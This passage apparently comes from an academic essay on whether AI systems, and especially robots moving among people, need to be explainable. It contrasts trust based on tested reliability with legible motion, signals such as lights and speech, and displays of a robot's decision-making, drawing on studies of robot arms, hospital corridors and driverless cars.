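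The requirement exists to protect autonomy and equal standing, so anything else that protects them equally well would satisfy it. Vredenburgh similarly allows that institutions sometimes do better to reduce people's need for explanations than to supply more of them. Patients might need to understand very little about a robot that always kept its distance, always gave way and never stopped at the wrong bed.

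## The case that tested reliability is enough

Suppose the hospital could show the patient that the robot had made half a million trips without hurting anyone. Several philosophers think this kind of track record is a better reason to trust an AI system than any account of how it works, and that demanding explanations can do harm. They wrote mainly about software that diagnoses diseases, classifies images or assesses loan applications.

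### The principle they oppose

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, with 47 principles in total. Most fitted under the four already used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. Floridi and Cowls added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

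They defended the new principle, explicability, by arguing that the other four depend on it. People cannot tell whether AI is doing good or harm unless they understand its effects. They cannot sensibly choose whether to hand a decision to a machine unless they know how it would act in their place. To hold the right people accountable for a bad outcome, they have to find out why it happened. Knowing how a machine would act does not require access to its internals, so explicability covers comprehensible behaviour as well as readable mechanisms. Its critics mostly attack the demand for mechanisms and reasons.

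### Which decisions need reasons?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the requirement for an explanation should depend on whether a decision could harm someone, rather than on who or what makes it, as the principle has it. If Robbins's daughter hits her brother, she owes an explanation. If she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, nothing is wrong, and nobody concludes that children in general must be able to explain their actions. By the same test, an explanation is needed for refusing a loan but not for a move in the board game Go.

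Robbins also thinks that explainable machine learning does not help with the harmful decisions. A loan officer can use a program's explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, such as debt and income, and which are not, such as height. But someone who knows that could write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins calls this a catch-22, and would use hard-coded rules for any decision that needs explaining and limit opaque systems to the rest.

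Opaque systems can still do plenty of useful work. One algorithm listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it was 93% accurate, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, unless operators have come to rely on it. Another algorithm classifies photographs of moles more accurately than dermatologists, who find it hard to say what a malignant mole looks like. A false alarm leads only to a biopsy. The algorithm does worse on dark skin, but Robbins regards this as a problem with its accuracy rather than with the reasons for its classifications.

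The catch-22 is the weakest part of this case. Buijsman (2023) points out in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that people can often recognise a good reason without being able to write down the rule behind it. For example, they can judge whether someone drives well but cannot fully describe how to drive. A nurse would accept a hand on the bed rail as a good reason for the robot arm to stop, but would reject a white sleeve. Writing a program that recognises hands in any light and position is far harder, which is why engineers turned to machine learning.

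### Results before theories

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never had the explanations that people now demand from machines. As Buijsman recounts, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it remains uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that the drugs worked, ideally from randomised trials, justified using them. Acting on a theory could even be dangerous. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was false. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can follow its reasoning, more patients will be misdiagnosed.

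Buijsman replies that diagnostic software should be compared with the doctor who prescribes a drug, not with the drug itself, because the software takes over the doctor's part. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still explain why they prescribed it for a particular patient, and a colleague can check whether the reason was good.

A theory of knowledge also supports trust based on results. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) note that a computer simulation takes far too many steps for any human to check. They call a process epistemically opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its result. If trust depended on checking every step, scientists could not trust their own simulations. Durán and Formanek therefore adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true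 beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, the next one will probably be good too.

Evidence of reliability then has to come from outside the process, and Durán and Formanek name four sources. Engineers can verify that the software correctly implements its design and validate its results against real-world measurements. They can build several quite different models and see whether they all give the same result. They can review past successes and failures, and they can ask experts, although expert judgement is weak evidence by itself. Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms more broadly.

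For the hospital robot, this would mean tests of the braking software, trials on a mock ward, simulations by independent teams, and a log of incidents at other hospitals. Durán and Formanek are stricter than Goldman because they expect anyone who relies on such evidence to be able to give reasons for trusting it, so a manufacturer could not simply declare its robot well tested. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* includes the public among those who have to assess a system's trustworthiness rather than assume it. Patients can't evaluate braking data, so in practice someone independent would have to do it for them.

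### Interpretability as a means

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, asks what people want interpretability for. The word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Its most obvious meaning is an account of what caused the output, but that is often not what people want. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison of such an account to a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

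Krishnan argues that interpretability is usually a means to an end that people can reach in other ways. They can measure an algorithm's accuracy to find out whether they are justified in believing its outputs. They can check for discrimination by comparing its results for different groups and examining the training data. If it disagrees with a human expert, they can test which features of the case it responds to. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

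Buijsman doubts that these substitutes do everything that reasons do. A good average record justifies trust in a system generally, but not in its answer to an unusual case. Software can flag a case as unusual without showing whether the system handled it sensibly. Buijsman concedes that this is not a positive argument for requiring explanations, and has since set out to give one in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026).

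Krishnan's question is worth asking about robots. A patient lying beside a moving robot arm wants to avoid being hit. A correct prediction of the arm's next movement would help, and so would a barrier, but reading the network's weights would not.

### Do people meet the same standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. Judges and doctors cannot observe what happens in their own brains, and the reasons they give may leave out what influenced them. People still accept their explanations in terms of beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues see little reason to demand a deeper explanation from a machine. Similarly, Peters argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that it can be rational to trust scientists even though irrelevant features can unconsciously influence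 how they classify data.

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from humans. They apply this to automated transport. One good reason for a higher standard is that people know roughly how other people go wrong. They have some idea of what a tired porter might do, but wouldn't guess that a robot arm stops for white sleeves. A fault in a robot's controller can also do more widespread harm than a porter's odd habit, which affects one ward, because a manufacturer may install the same controller in thousands of robots.

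The comparison with humans helps the opponents less than it first appears to, because people in shared spaces already meet a demanding standard. Goffman's pedestrians could not see into each other's brains, but they used their whole bodies to show each other where they were going. Robots held to the same standard as a porter would have to make their behaviour comprehensible, even if their internals stayed opaque.

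Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite view to Zerilli and colleagues. They hold that people will never be able to trust a learning system, however accurate, without knowing its intent. They contrast such systems with aircraft landing gear, which people can trust because engineers have formally verified what it will do. This requirement seems too strict, since people have long trusted animals that learn but cannot state their intentions.

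### Guide dogs and horses

A blind person walking in traffic with a guide dog relies on an animal that cannot explain its behaviour. Trainers teach the dog to disobey a command that would take its handler in front of a car. If the dog refuses to move, the handler may not know whether it has noticed a car, a hole or a low branch. The handler trusts the dog because of its selection, training and record, which are the kind of evidence that Durán and Formanek recommend.

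But the handler also understands much of the dog's behaviour. The two train together before they start work, and the handler can feel through the harness when the dog slows or turns. The handler knows that a stop means danger or an obstacle, and can check for a kerb with a foot.

Horses are a better comparison for bystanders, who have had no such training. People who live near horses learn to keep away from the hind legs and to treat flattened ears as a warning, and some riders tie a red ribbon to the tail of a horse that kicks. The ribbon shows strangers where the danger is without explaining why the horse kicks.

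The animal comparison therefore supports the opponents on reasons and internals, but not on behaviour. It also makes robots look easier to live with than they are. People have had thousands of years to learn how dogs and horses behave, but a robot may be a new model, and a software update can change its behaviour overnight.

### What the requirement costs

Comprehensible behaviour can slow a machine down. If a robot gives a two-second warning before each of 400 turns a day, it loses about 13 minutes. A robot also tends to take a longer route when it moves in a way that makes its goal clear. In an emergency, any delay may be unacceptable.

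Signals also take up people's attention. Robbins notes that a person in an automated car may be unable to grasp the situation in time to act, so giving them more information would not put them in control. On a ward, every robot that speaks or flashes competes with the alarms on medical equipment. Nurses who hear forty harmless announcements in a shift may well ignore an important one.

Some information is private or risky to reveal. A robot that displays its next stop may show visitors which clinic a patient attends, and one that announces an opioid delivery gives a thief useful information.

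People can also exploit a machine if they know that it will give way. A pedestrian who considers being hit a million times worse than waiting will step out in front of a car only if they think the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. Few pedestrians would trust a human driver that much, but they might trust a driverless car that always yields. Adam Millard-Ball modelled this situation in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) and concluded that pedestrians could behave with impunity, which would slow the cars down in cities. Children could similarly keep a delivery robot stuck outside a school by standing in its way.

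This last drawback arises mostly because the machine yields. People would soon learn from experience that it always stops, and a company could prevent that only by keeping them afraid that it might not. A better understanding of the machine's limits would even protect some of the people who exploit it, since a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs nearly six metres to stop, even if it always yields. Still, the demands on time and attention and the loss of privacy are good reasons to prefer a few simple cues to constant explanation, and to let other needs sometimes outweigh the requirement.

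### From the clinic to the corridor

The arguments about diagnosis are much weaker when applied to a machine that moves among people. A program that classifies moles is equally accurate on a set of photographs regardless of what patients think of it, and a doctor can order a biopsy before anyone acts on its answer. A robot arm's output is a movement, which takes effect at once. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling for autonomous systems, but not for medical AI as a whole.

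Robbins's test also counts against applying his argument to embodied AI. Almost any movement of a robot arm beside a bed could hurt the patient, so it would need an explanation, and Robbins would not allow machine learning to control the arm. That is much stricter than requiring comprehensible behaviour. Robbins also holds that explanations are for the person who uses an algorithm, such as the doctor, because that person must be able to overrule it, but when a robot moves through a corridor, the person who has to act is often a bystander.

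The comparison with drugs fails too. In many drug trials, researchers don't tell patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, so that expectations don't distort the result. Researchers couldn't test a robot this way, because what people expect of it partly determines whether they get hurt. In West Hollywood, the scooter ran into the delivery robot even though the robot had stopped.

Suppose that a hospital robot often stops suddenly. One in 10,000 encounters with staff, who expect this, ends in a collision, compared with ten in 10,000 encounters with visitors, who do not. At night, nine out of ten people in the corridor are staff, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 collisions per 10,000 encounters. During visiting hours, half are visitors, and the rate almost triples to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5, although the robot's hardware and software have not changed.

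The robot's reliability therefore cannot be measured apart from what the people around it understand. Durán and Formanek's account leaves room for this. On their account, a process that was reliable in one situation can be expected to be reliable only in similar ones, and validation has to match the intended use. People are part of the situation, so a test on an empty floor, or with the manufacturer's own employees, does not show how safe the robot will be among visitors. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity in medical AI a problem where it threatens a system's performance in new settings or the joint decisions of clinicians and machines. Similar problems arise for a robot in a busy corridor, since every ward is different and avoiding a collision is a joint task for the robot and the people around it.

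### Could the tests include the public?

Opponents can reply that if the robot is tested among real patients and visitors, the injury rate already reflects whatever people do or don't understand. If that rate is low enough, it would seem pointless to require comprehensibility as well. For safety alone this is correct in principle, because the aim is to prevent injuries, and understanding is only a means to that.

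Such a test is very hard to complete in practice. If the chance of a serious injury is p per encounter, the chance of seeing none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need this figure to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p encounters without a serious injury. Showing that serious injuries happen less than once in a million encounters would take about three million encounters without one. Most of the people involved would be bystanders who never agreed to take part in a test. Testers might have to start again after a major software update, and people's behaviour also changes as they get used to the robot.

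Testing comprehension is much quicker than building up a record of injuries. Designers can show 100 visitors the robot approaching and ask which side it will pass on. If 40 get it wrong, the designers have found a hazard before it has injured anyone. The test doesn't replace the injury record, because people may answer correctly and still react too late, but designers can act on its results while that record is still too short to be informative.

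*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) also proposes judging opaque systems by their observable behaviour, using a hypothetical driverless bus as an example. Brophy considers narrow predictability a poor standard for complex moral decisions because they need flexibility. That may be right for deciding whether to leave the route to help a sick passenger, but it is less convincing for pulling away from a stop, when a cyclist alongside needs the bus to do what buses normally do.

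### Behaviour without internals

This reply to the opponents establishes that people near a moving machine need to understand its behaviour, especially what it will do next and what its limits are, but not that they need to understand its internals. Visitors can form correct expectations of a robot that moves consistently, even if its network is unreadable.

A simplified account of how a system works may be enough. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation which only approximates a system's reasoning can still improve users' functional understanding and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. A visitor could similarly benefit from the rule that the robot stops for anyone within a metre but does not detect objects below knee height. The rule leaves out nearly everything about the controller, but it must be true of the robot's behaviour, which only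 testing can show.

Engineers may still need to inspect a robot's internal workings, for instance to discover that an arm stops for white sleeves instead of hands. Krishnan would rightly call inspection one tool among several, since a trial with bare arms would also expose the fault. The opponents are also right that results are enough to judge most of what goes on inside a robot, such as how it plans its battery use or chooses a grip on a cup, because nobody nearby has to respond to these choices.

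They are right about some whole machines too. Only people who go inside a robot's fence to repair it need to know whether it is switched off or waiting. People also need to understand little about very slow machines, because they have time to correct a wrong guess. In the two seconds it might take someone to notice their mistake, a soft cleaning robot moving at 10 centimetres per second covers 20 centimetres, while a robot at walking pace covers nearly three metres. The slow robot still needs to make a sound if blind patients use the corridor, because they could trip over it.

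## Movement and signals that show what a robot will do

If bystanders need to know what a robot will do next but not how its controller works, designers can concentrate on what people see and hear. They can change how the robot moves, or keep its movement the same and add lights, sounds or words. Roboticists have worked out the mathematics of clear movement in some detail and have tested both approaches on people, mostly in laboratories and on video.

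### How a movement gives away its goal

Dragan and Srinivasa expressed legibility (how clearly a movement reveals its goal) and predictability (how well it fits a known goal) as formulas. They start from a cost, C, that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The observer treats cheap paths as likely and expensive ones as unlikely but not impossible:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C)

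The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, so the most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost.

An observer who does not know the goal has to work backwards from the movement so far, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The other factor is harder to calculate, because the robot could finish its movement in endless ways. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it by considering only the cheapest way to finish. Suppose the robot started at S and has reached Q, and V(x) is the cost of the cheapest path from a point x to the goal. Then:

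P(movement so far | goal) ≈ exp(−[C(S to Q) + V(Q) − V(S)])

The expression in square brackets measures the detour, which is the extra cost of reaching the goal by way of Q instead of directly. A goal becomes improbable if the robot would be making a large detour to reach it. The formula quantifies how infants, as Csibra and Gergely found, infer goals by assuming that action is efficient.

Suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup at (3, 10) and another at (−3, 10). The observer thinks both cups are equally likely targets and expects the hand to take a short path, so judges paths by length alone. The hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup. At (0.6, 2), a fifth of the way there, it has made no detour if its target is the right-hand cup and a detour of only 0.42 if its target is the left-hand one. The observer therefore gives the right-hand cup a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.42)),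 or about 60%.

Now suppose the hand goes to (2, 2) first and then straight to the cup. At (2, 2) the detour is 0.45 for the right-hand cup and 1.82 for the left-hand one. The difference is 1.37, which gives a probability of about 80% that the hand is heading for the right-hand cup. On the straight path, the observer would not be this sure until the hand was almost halfway to the cup. The table also includes a much wider swing, through (6, 2). Its last column compares how probable each path is to someone who already knows the goal.

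| Path to the right-hand cup | Probability of that cup at height 2 | Extra length | Probability of the path, relative to the straight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60% | none | 1 |
| Through (2, 2) | 80% | 4% | 0.64 |
| Through (6, 2) | 97% | 42% | 0.01 |

Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early moments. Their software starts with the most efficient path and adjusts it in small steps to raise the score. The resulting paths bend away from the wrong object, much as an animator would exaggerate a character's reach, although nobody programmed the software to exaggerate.

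### When clear movement stops being clear

Legibility and predictability conflict when a robot reaches for one of two cups, because the start of the most efficient path to one cup is almost as efficient a way to reach the other. The hand can make its target clearer only by taking a less efficient path, and the closer together the cups are, the further that path has to bend. If there is only one cup, the straight path is both predictable and legible.

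Bending the path does not help when a robot is heading for the middle of three objects in a row. A swing to either side would suggest one of the neighbouring objects, so the straight path is the clearest available. A hospital robot heading for the middle bed of three has the same difficulty and would need some other signal. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that a legible path can run closer to an obstacle than people expect. On a ward, designers would have to make sure that a robot following such a path did not brush past equipment such as a drip stand.

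According to the formula, the swing through (6, 2) is the clearest of the three paths, but a person watching would probably wonder whether the hand was going for either cup. The formula goes wrong because it divides all the probability between the listed goals and leaves none for "something else" or "it is broken". Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set an upper limit, β, on the cost of the path, and let the software improve legibility only within that limit.

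They tested this limit on 297 people, who watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they thought they knew which. Each person saw one of seven versions, from the most predictable path (β = 0) to a very exaggerated one (β = 320). Scores for fast, correct answers rose up to β = 40 and did not improve after that. The scores did not fall significantly either, because people who saw the most exaggerated path mostly answered at the very start or waited until the end.

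In a follow-up, 90 people therefore saw only the first half of a path, guessed the goal and rated their confidence. They were more confident at β = 40 than at either extreme. At β = 320 they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. So some exaggeration helps, but the right amount has to be found by testing people, because the formula does not show when they stop believing that the dot is heading for one of the goals.

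### The cost that people actually expect

An earlier experiment tested the two definitions on 432 people, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the real one matched it on a seven-point scale. Predictable movement scored 0.8 points higher than legible movement on average. Other participants stopped the video once they could name the goal. On a scale that combined speed and accuracy, legible movement scored 6.75 and predictable movement 5.73. Random answers would have scored about 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

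HERB was an exception, because people did not find its "predictable" path any more predictable than the legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and why, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to reach straight in without knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support.

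This is a serious limitation for machines in public places. The mathematics is only as accurate as the designer's guess about C, and C depends on what the observer thinks the robot's body can do. A standard path may be clear to most people if the robot is a simple shape on wheels, but an unfamiliar arm with seven joints will need testing with the people who will stand next to it.

### Making tea with a robot

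Watching a video is also much easier than working beside a moving arm. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant gathered the ingredients for that colour. Participants who recognised the cup early could start sooner.

Each participant worked with three kinds of robot movement. Functional movement only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, and could twist on the way. Predictable movement was efficient, and legible movement bent away from the wrong cup. All three movements took the same time. The important test was an order for which the two possible cups stood close together.

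In that test, participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 were quicker. Identification was by far the slowest with functional movement. But the time to complete the whole order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable movement. Some people who had recognised the cup early looked back at the robot to check, and lost some of the time they had gained. When the cups stood far apart, participants did not identify the right one any sooner with legible movement.

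The comparison with functional movement is somewhat unfair. A functional planner produces a different path each time, and the researchers deliberately used the least legible of a small set to find out what happens when a path is accidentally deceptive. Several participants saw intentions in the robot's movement. One said the robot "tricked me", and others thought it was searching or choosing at random. Most of them still kept working while the arm was moving, and complained that it was hard to coordinate with, not that it was dangerous.

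Participants also rated the legible movement as at least as predictable as the efficient one, and some described it as direct. But when 16 other people watched videos without doing a task, about 70% said the efficient movement was closer to what they had expected. People who find a movement helpful apparently come to see it as natural. A manufacturer that asks customers whether its robot moves "as expected" may therefore learn whether they found its movement helpful, but not whether they could have predicted it.

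### Which way will it pass?

A pedestrian in a corridor seldom cares about a robot's final destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compares a robot that signals its destination with one that signals the side on which it will pass. The 45 participants walked up and down a two-metre-wide corridor, sticking coloured labels on a board at each end, and repeatedly met a slow wheeled robot coming the other way.

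The researchers measured how long before the closest approach each encounter was settled, meaning that robot and person were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, measured between their centres, and stayed that way. They also calculated the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision:

| What the robot's movement signalled | Encounter settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
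|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 seconds | 9% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 seconds | 14% |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 seconds | 18% |
| A passing side adapted to the person (two methods) | 1.16 and 1.63 seconds | 19% and 23% |

The robot and the walker approached each other at roughly 1.4 metres per second, so with the best method they had settled how to pass each other while still more than two metres apart. With no signal, they were about 40 centimetres apart by then. Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, because the clearest way for a robot to show that it is heading for the end of a corridor is to drive straight towards it, and the walker is in the way. Participants said that this robot ignored where they were.

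A robot that adapts to the person is more considerate as well as clearer, so the good results for the adaptive methods do not isolate the effect of clarity. The results for the robot that chose its side at random come closer. It often went against the side that people preferred, yet encounters with it were settled almost a second earlier than with the robot that signalled nothing. Participants still rated it less competent than the adaptive robots, and one complained that it did not adapt to their walking style. Goffman similarly observed that people on pavements show their course and also give way a little.

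Even with the best method, people did 77% of the avoiding, much like the travellers who met the airport's cleaning robots. Legible movement makes it easier for people to avoid a robot and gives them more time to do it, but it does not by itself make the split between people and robots fair.

Goyal and colleagues also asked what happens when people are not paying attention. Their formula accounts for this by dividing the cost by a number λ that grows with distraction. If λ is 2, the observer of the two cups is 55% sure at (0.6, 2) instead of 60%, and about two-thirds sure at (2, 2) instead of 80%. A second group of 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They settled encounters 1.8 to 2.4 seconds ahead with the adaptive robots, and 0.8 seconds ahead with the robot that signalled nothing.

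These distracted walkers rated all the robots much the same, although their own movements differed. The undistracted participants also gave similar answers for all five methods when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. To find out whether people understand a robot, designers should therefore measure what people do, or ask them to predict its next move, rather than rely on their impressions. The timing analysis was added after the main study, and the robot never exceeded 0.33 metres per second. The undistracted participants were university volunteers with an average age of 22, and patients with walking frames might respond quite differently.

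### Showing a person that the robot has understood

Movement can also show what a robot has inferred about its user's goal. In shared control, a technique meant for people with motor impairments, the user steers a robot arm with a joystick while software predicts which object the user wants and helps the arm reach it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user cannot tell from an efficient movement whether the prediction is correct, so the user has to keep steering.

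*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that assists its user with movements that show which of two objects the software has inferred the user wants. At each moment, the software compares possible movements by how much closer they bring the arm to that object, and by how much more typical they are of a user who wants it than of one who wants the other. The arm takes more control as the software becomes more confident in its inference.

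In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot and stopped halfway to say which goal the software had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, and in 96% or 99% with legible assistance, depending on its strength. Some found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred less clear movement that gave them more control. Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but increased the task time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

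This partly answers Suchman's complaint that users could not tell when the photocopier had misinterpreted them. A user who can see that the arm is going for the wrong box can correct it at once. But Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the software was confident and wrong. They concede that the arm's greater authority might then make the error harder to overrule, even if the user notices it sooner.

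A clear movement can also put pressure on people, which was the purpose in *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026). In an experiment with 30 people, a participant carried an object to one of four handover points while a robot came to meet them. If the robot calculated that another point would be better, it steered between the two points so that the participant would notice and change course. If the participant kept going, the robot could slow down and ask which point they preferred. Bo and colleagues report that this improved coordination.

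Such a hint is acceptable between partners in a shared task, particularly if the robot asks when the hint fails. In a corridor, however, a company could use the same method to make pedestrians move out of its robots' way, and they would have reason to object even if they understood the robots perfectly well. Comprehensible behaviour lets people respond to what a machine is going to do, but it doesn't settle whether the machine should have the right of way.

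### Clear movement from learned controllers

Most of these methods use a planner that calculates a path from an explicit objective function, but many newer robots learn their movements from demonstrations. A diffusion policy is a learned controller that refines random numbers into a movement, as π0 does. Bronars, Cheng and Xu trained one on human demonstrations in *Legibility Diffuser* (2024) and steered the refinement towards movements that keep away from the wrong goal.

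Their method always exaggerates, even when nobody could mistake the goal. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) tried to remedy this in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. They trained an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations per task, froze it, and added two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legibility network if another object lies inside an ellipse drawn around the route to the target, and the efficiency network otherwise.

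On a combined score for clarity and efficiency, their arm did almost as well as Legibility Diffuser when the objects were close together (0.58 against 0.61) and much better when the goal was obvious (0.74 against 0.43). This is how a robot should behave if clarity is an ethical requirement that competes with other needs, since it spends time on being clear only where someone might misread it.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets a designer set how clearly a robot's movement reveals its goal, using a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the robot moves as legibly as possible, around 0 it moves predictably, and at −1 it keeps its goal ambiguous for as long as it can. Designers can therefore also use it to hide a robot's goal, which connects it with movement designed to deceive.

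Neither of these two newer systems has been tested with human observers. Shi and colleagues worked only in simulation. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran theirs on a real arm, but left user studies for later. Both teams judged clarity by calculated scores, such as the distance between the robot and the wrong object. That distance can keep growing as the arm's movement becomes more exaggerated, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers lost confidence when the exaggeration went too far. The results are encouraging because they show that learned controllers can produce the shapes of movement that people found legible in earlier studies, but they are not evidence that people understand these robots.

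These methods also face practical obstacles. On the real arm, the software took about five seconds to compute a movement, which is acceptable for picking up a block but too slow for moving through a corridor with people in it. Both systems also need to be given the positions of the target and of the objects that someone might confuse with it. A vision-language-action model that goes straight from images to movements is not given these positions, so engineers would have to add a component that identifies what a bystander might mistake for the robot's target.

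### Lights, words and body language

Where movement is ambiguous or comes too late, designers can add a signal. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared several kinds on the same robot, a four-legged Spot from Boston Dynamics. They showed 210 people short videos in which the robot was about to turn, set off, pass someone or deal with a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants chose what it would do next from six answers. They were right in these proportions of cases:

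- 14% with no signal
- 44% with body language, such as leaning into a turn or crouching to give way
- 58% with lights
- 82% with a spoken phrase
- 88% with the same phrase as text

With no signal, participants did no better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body language tripled their accuracy but lowered their confidence slightly, to 4.2. Misplaced confidence is a greater safety problem than acknowledged ignorance, because people who know they cannot tell what a robot will do will probably keep their distance.

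The success of text and speech is less impressive than the percentages suggest. A robot that displays "TURNING LEFT" is directly stating the answer to a question about what it will do next. The videos also enlarged the display and had no traffic noise, and the viewers were sitting down with nothing else to do. Someone who meets the robot from behind cannot read its screen, and a visitor may not know the language. The postures were not optimised for clarity, so body language can probably achieve more than 44%.

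People were no more accurate when agreeing signals were combined than with speech or text alone. There is still reason to give important signals in two forms, because some patients cannot see or hear. When signals contradicted each other, people were less confident than when they agreed, but no less confident than with no signal. A robot whose lights indicate left while its body leans right should make people wary, but apparently does so only to a limited extent, so designers cannot count on bystanders to notice a faulty signal.

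### A live display of the robot's decisions

Words and lights of this kind announce the next action. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving robot transparency*, tested a display that shows what the controller is doing. They filmed a small wheeled robot as it moved around a room, and asked people what it was doing and why. According to a World Economic Forum account (2016), the people who saw only the robot made some mistakes about its purpose. Several were sure that it was trying to throw something into a bucket in the room. Others noticed an abstract picture and wondered whether the robot was going to complete it. Most of these viewers were graduates in professional jobs, and the researchers had not arranged the room to mislead anyone.

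A second, very similar group watched the same film beside a diagram of the robot's decision-making, in which the active parts of its plan lit up as the robot moved. This group understood the robot substantially better. Wortham and colleagues also found an improvement among people who watched the robot in person. In one of the conditions, better understanding came with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", so a display that corrects one misconception can encourage another.

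In a follow-up, *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its decisions aloud as it made them, for places where a screen is impractical. In their initial experiments, this improved understanding about as much as the display did.

Both methods take their information directly from the mechanism that selects the robot's actions, so they are faithful for the same reason SHRDLU's answers were. They also share SHRDLU's limitation, because they work only if the controller has named parts to display, and a learned network has millions of numbers instead. They suit people with time to watch, such as an operator, a trainee nurse or a curious patient, who could learn what the robot generally responds to and predict it better afterwards. They would not help someone stepping out of a lift in front of the robot, and the constant speech of several robots on one ward would be hard to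 bear.

### Driverless cars at the crossing

Manufacturers have proposed lights and text for driverless cars to replace the nod or wave of a human driver. Pedestrians may not miss these gestures much. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road Users Rarely Use Explicit Communication When Interacting in Today's Traffic*, observed 701 encounters at six places in three European countries. Drivers rarely flashed their headlights, sounded the horn or gestured, and pedestrians rarely gestured. Pedestrians who filled in a questionnaire after crossing were more likely to have used the vehicle's behaviour than any cue from the driver.

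To study how people treat a car with nobody at the wheel, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat for *Ghost Driver* (2016). They recorded how 67 people dealt with the car at a pedestrian crossing and a roundabout. People reported seeing no driver but managed the encounters smoothly, except when the car's movement misled them because it moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out.

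Other experiments added a display. In *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles*, Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017) mounted one on the front of a van made to look driverless. Pedestrians largely decided when to cross as they would with any other vehicle and made little use of the display, although many thought driverless cars ought to have one. In the same year, Ford drove a van with a disguised driver and a light bar through the streets of northern Virginia. White lights moving from side to side meant the van was about to yield, a steady light meant it was driving itself, and rapid blinking meant it was about to set off. Nobody could know what the signals meant without being told, so Ford wanted the whole industry to agree on one set.

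Pedestrians seem to rely more on a car's motion than on its signals, probably because they can see for themselves that it is slowing down, while a sign saying that it will stop could be wrong or meant for somebody else. Designers can therefore use braking to show that a car is giving way. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour that brakes at 2 metres per second squared has to start braking about 17 metres before the crossing to stop in time. If it brakes twice as hard, it can start about 9 metres away. The gentler braking shows a pedestrian about a second earlier that the car is giving way, and it requires no new equipment. The drawback, as with the bent path to the cup, is a slightly slower journey.

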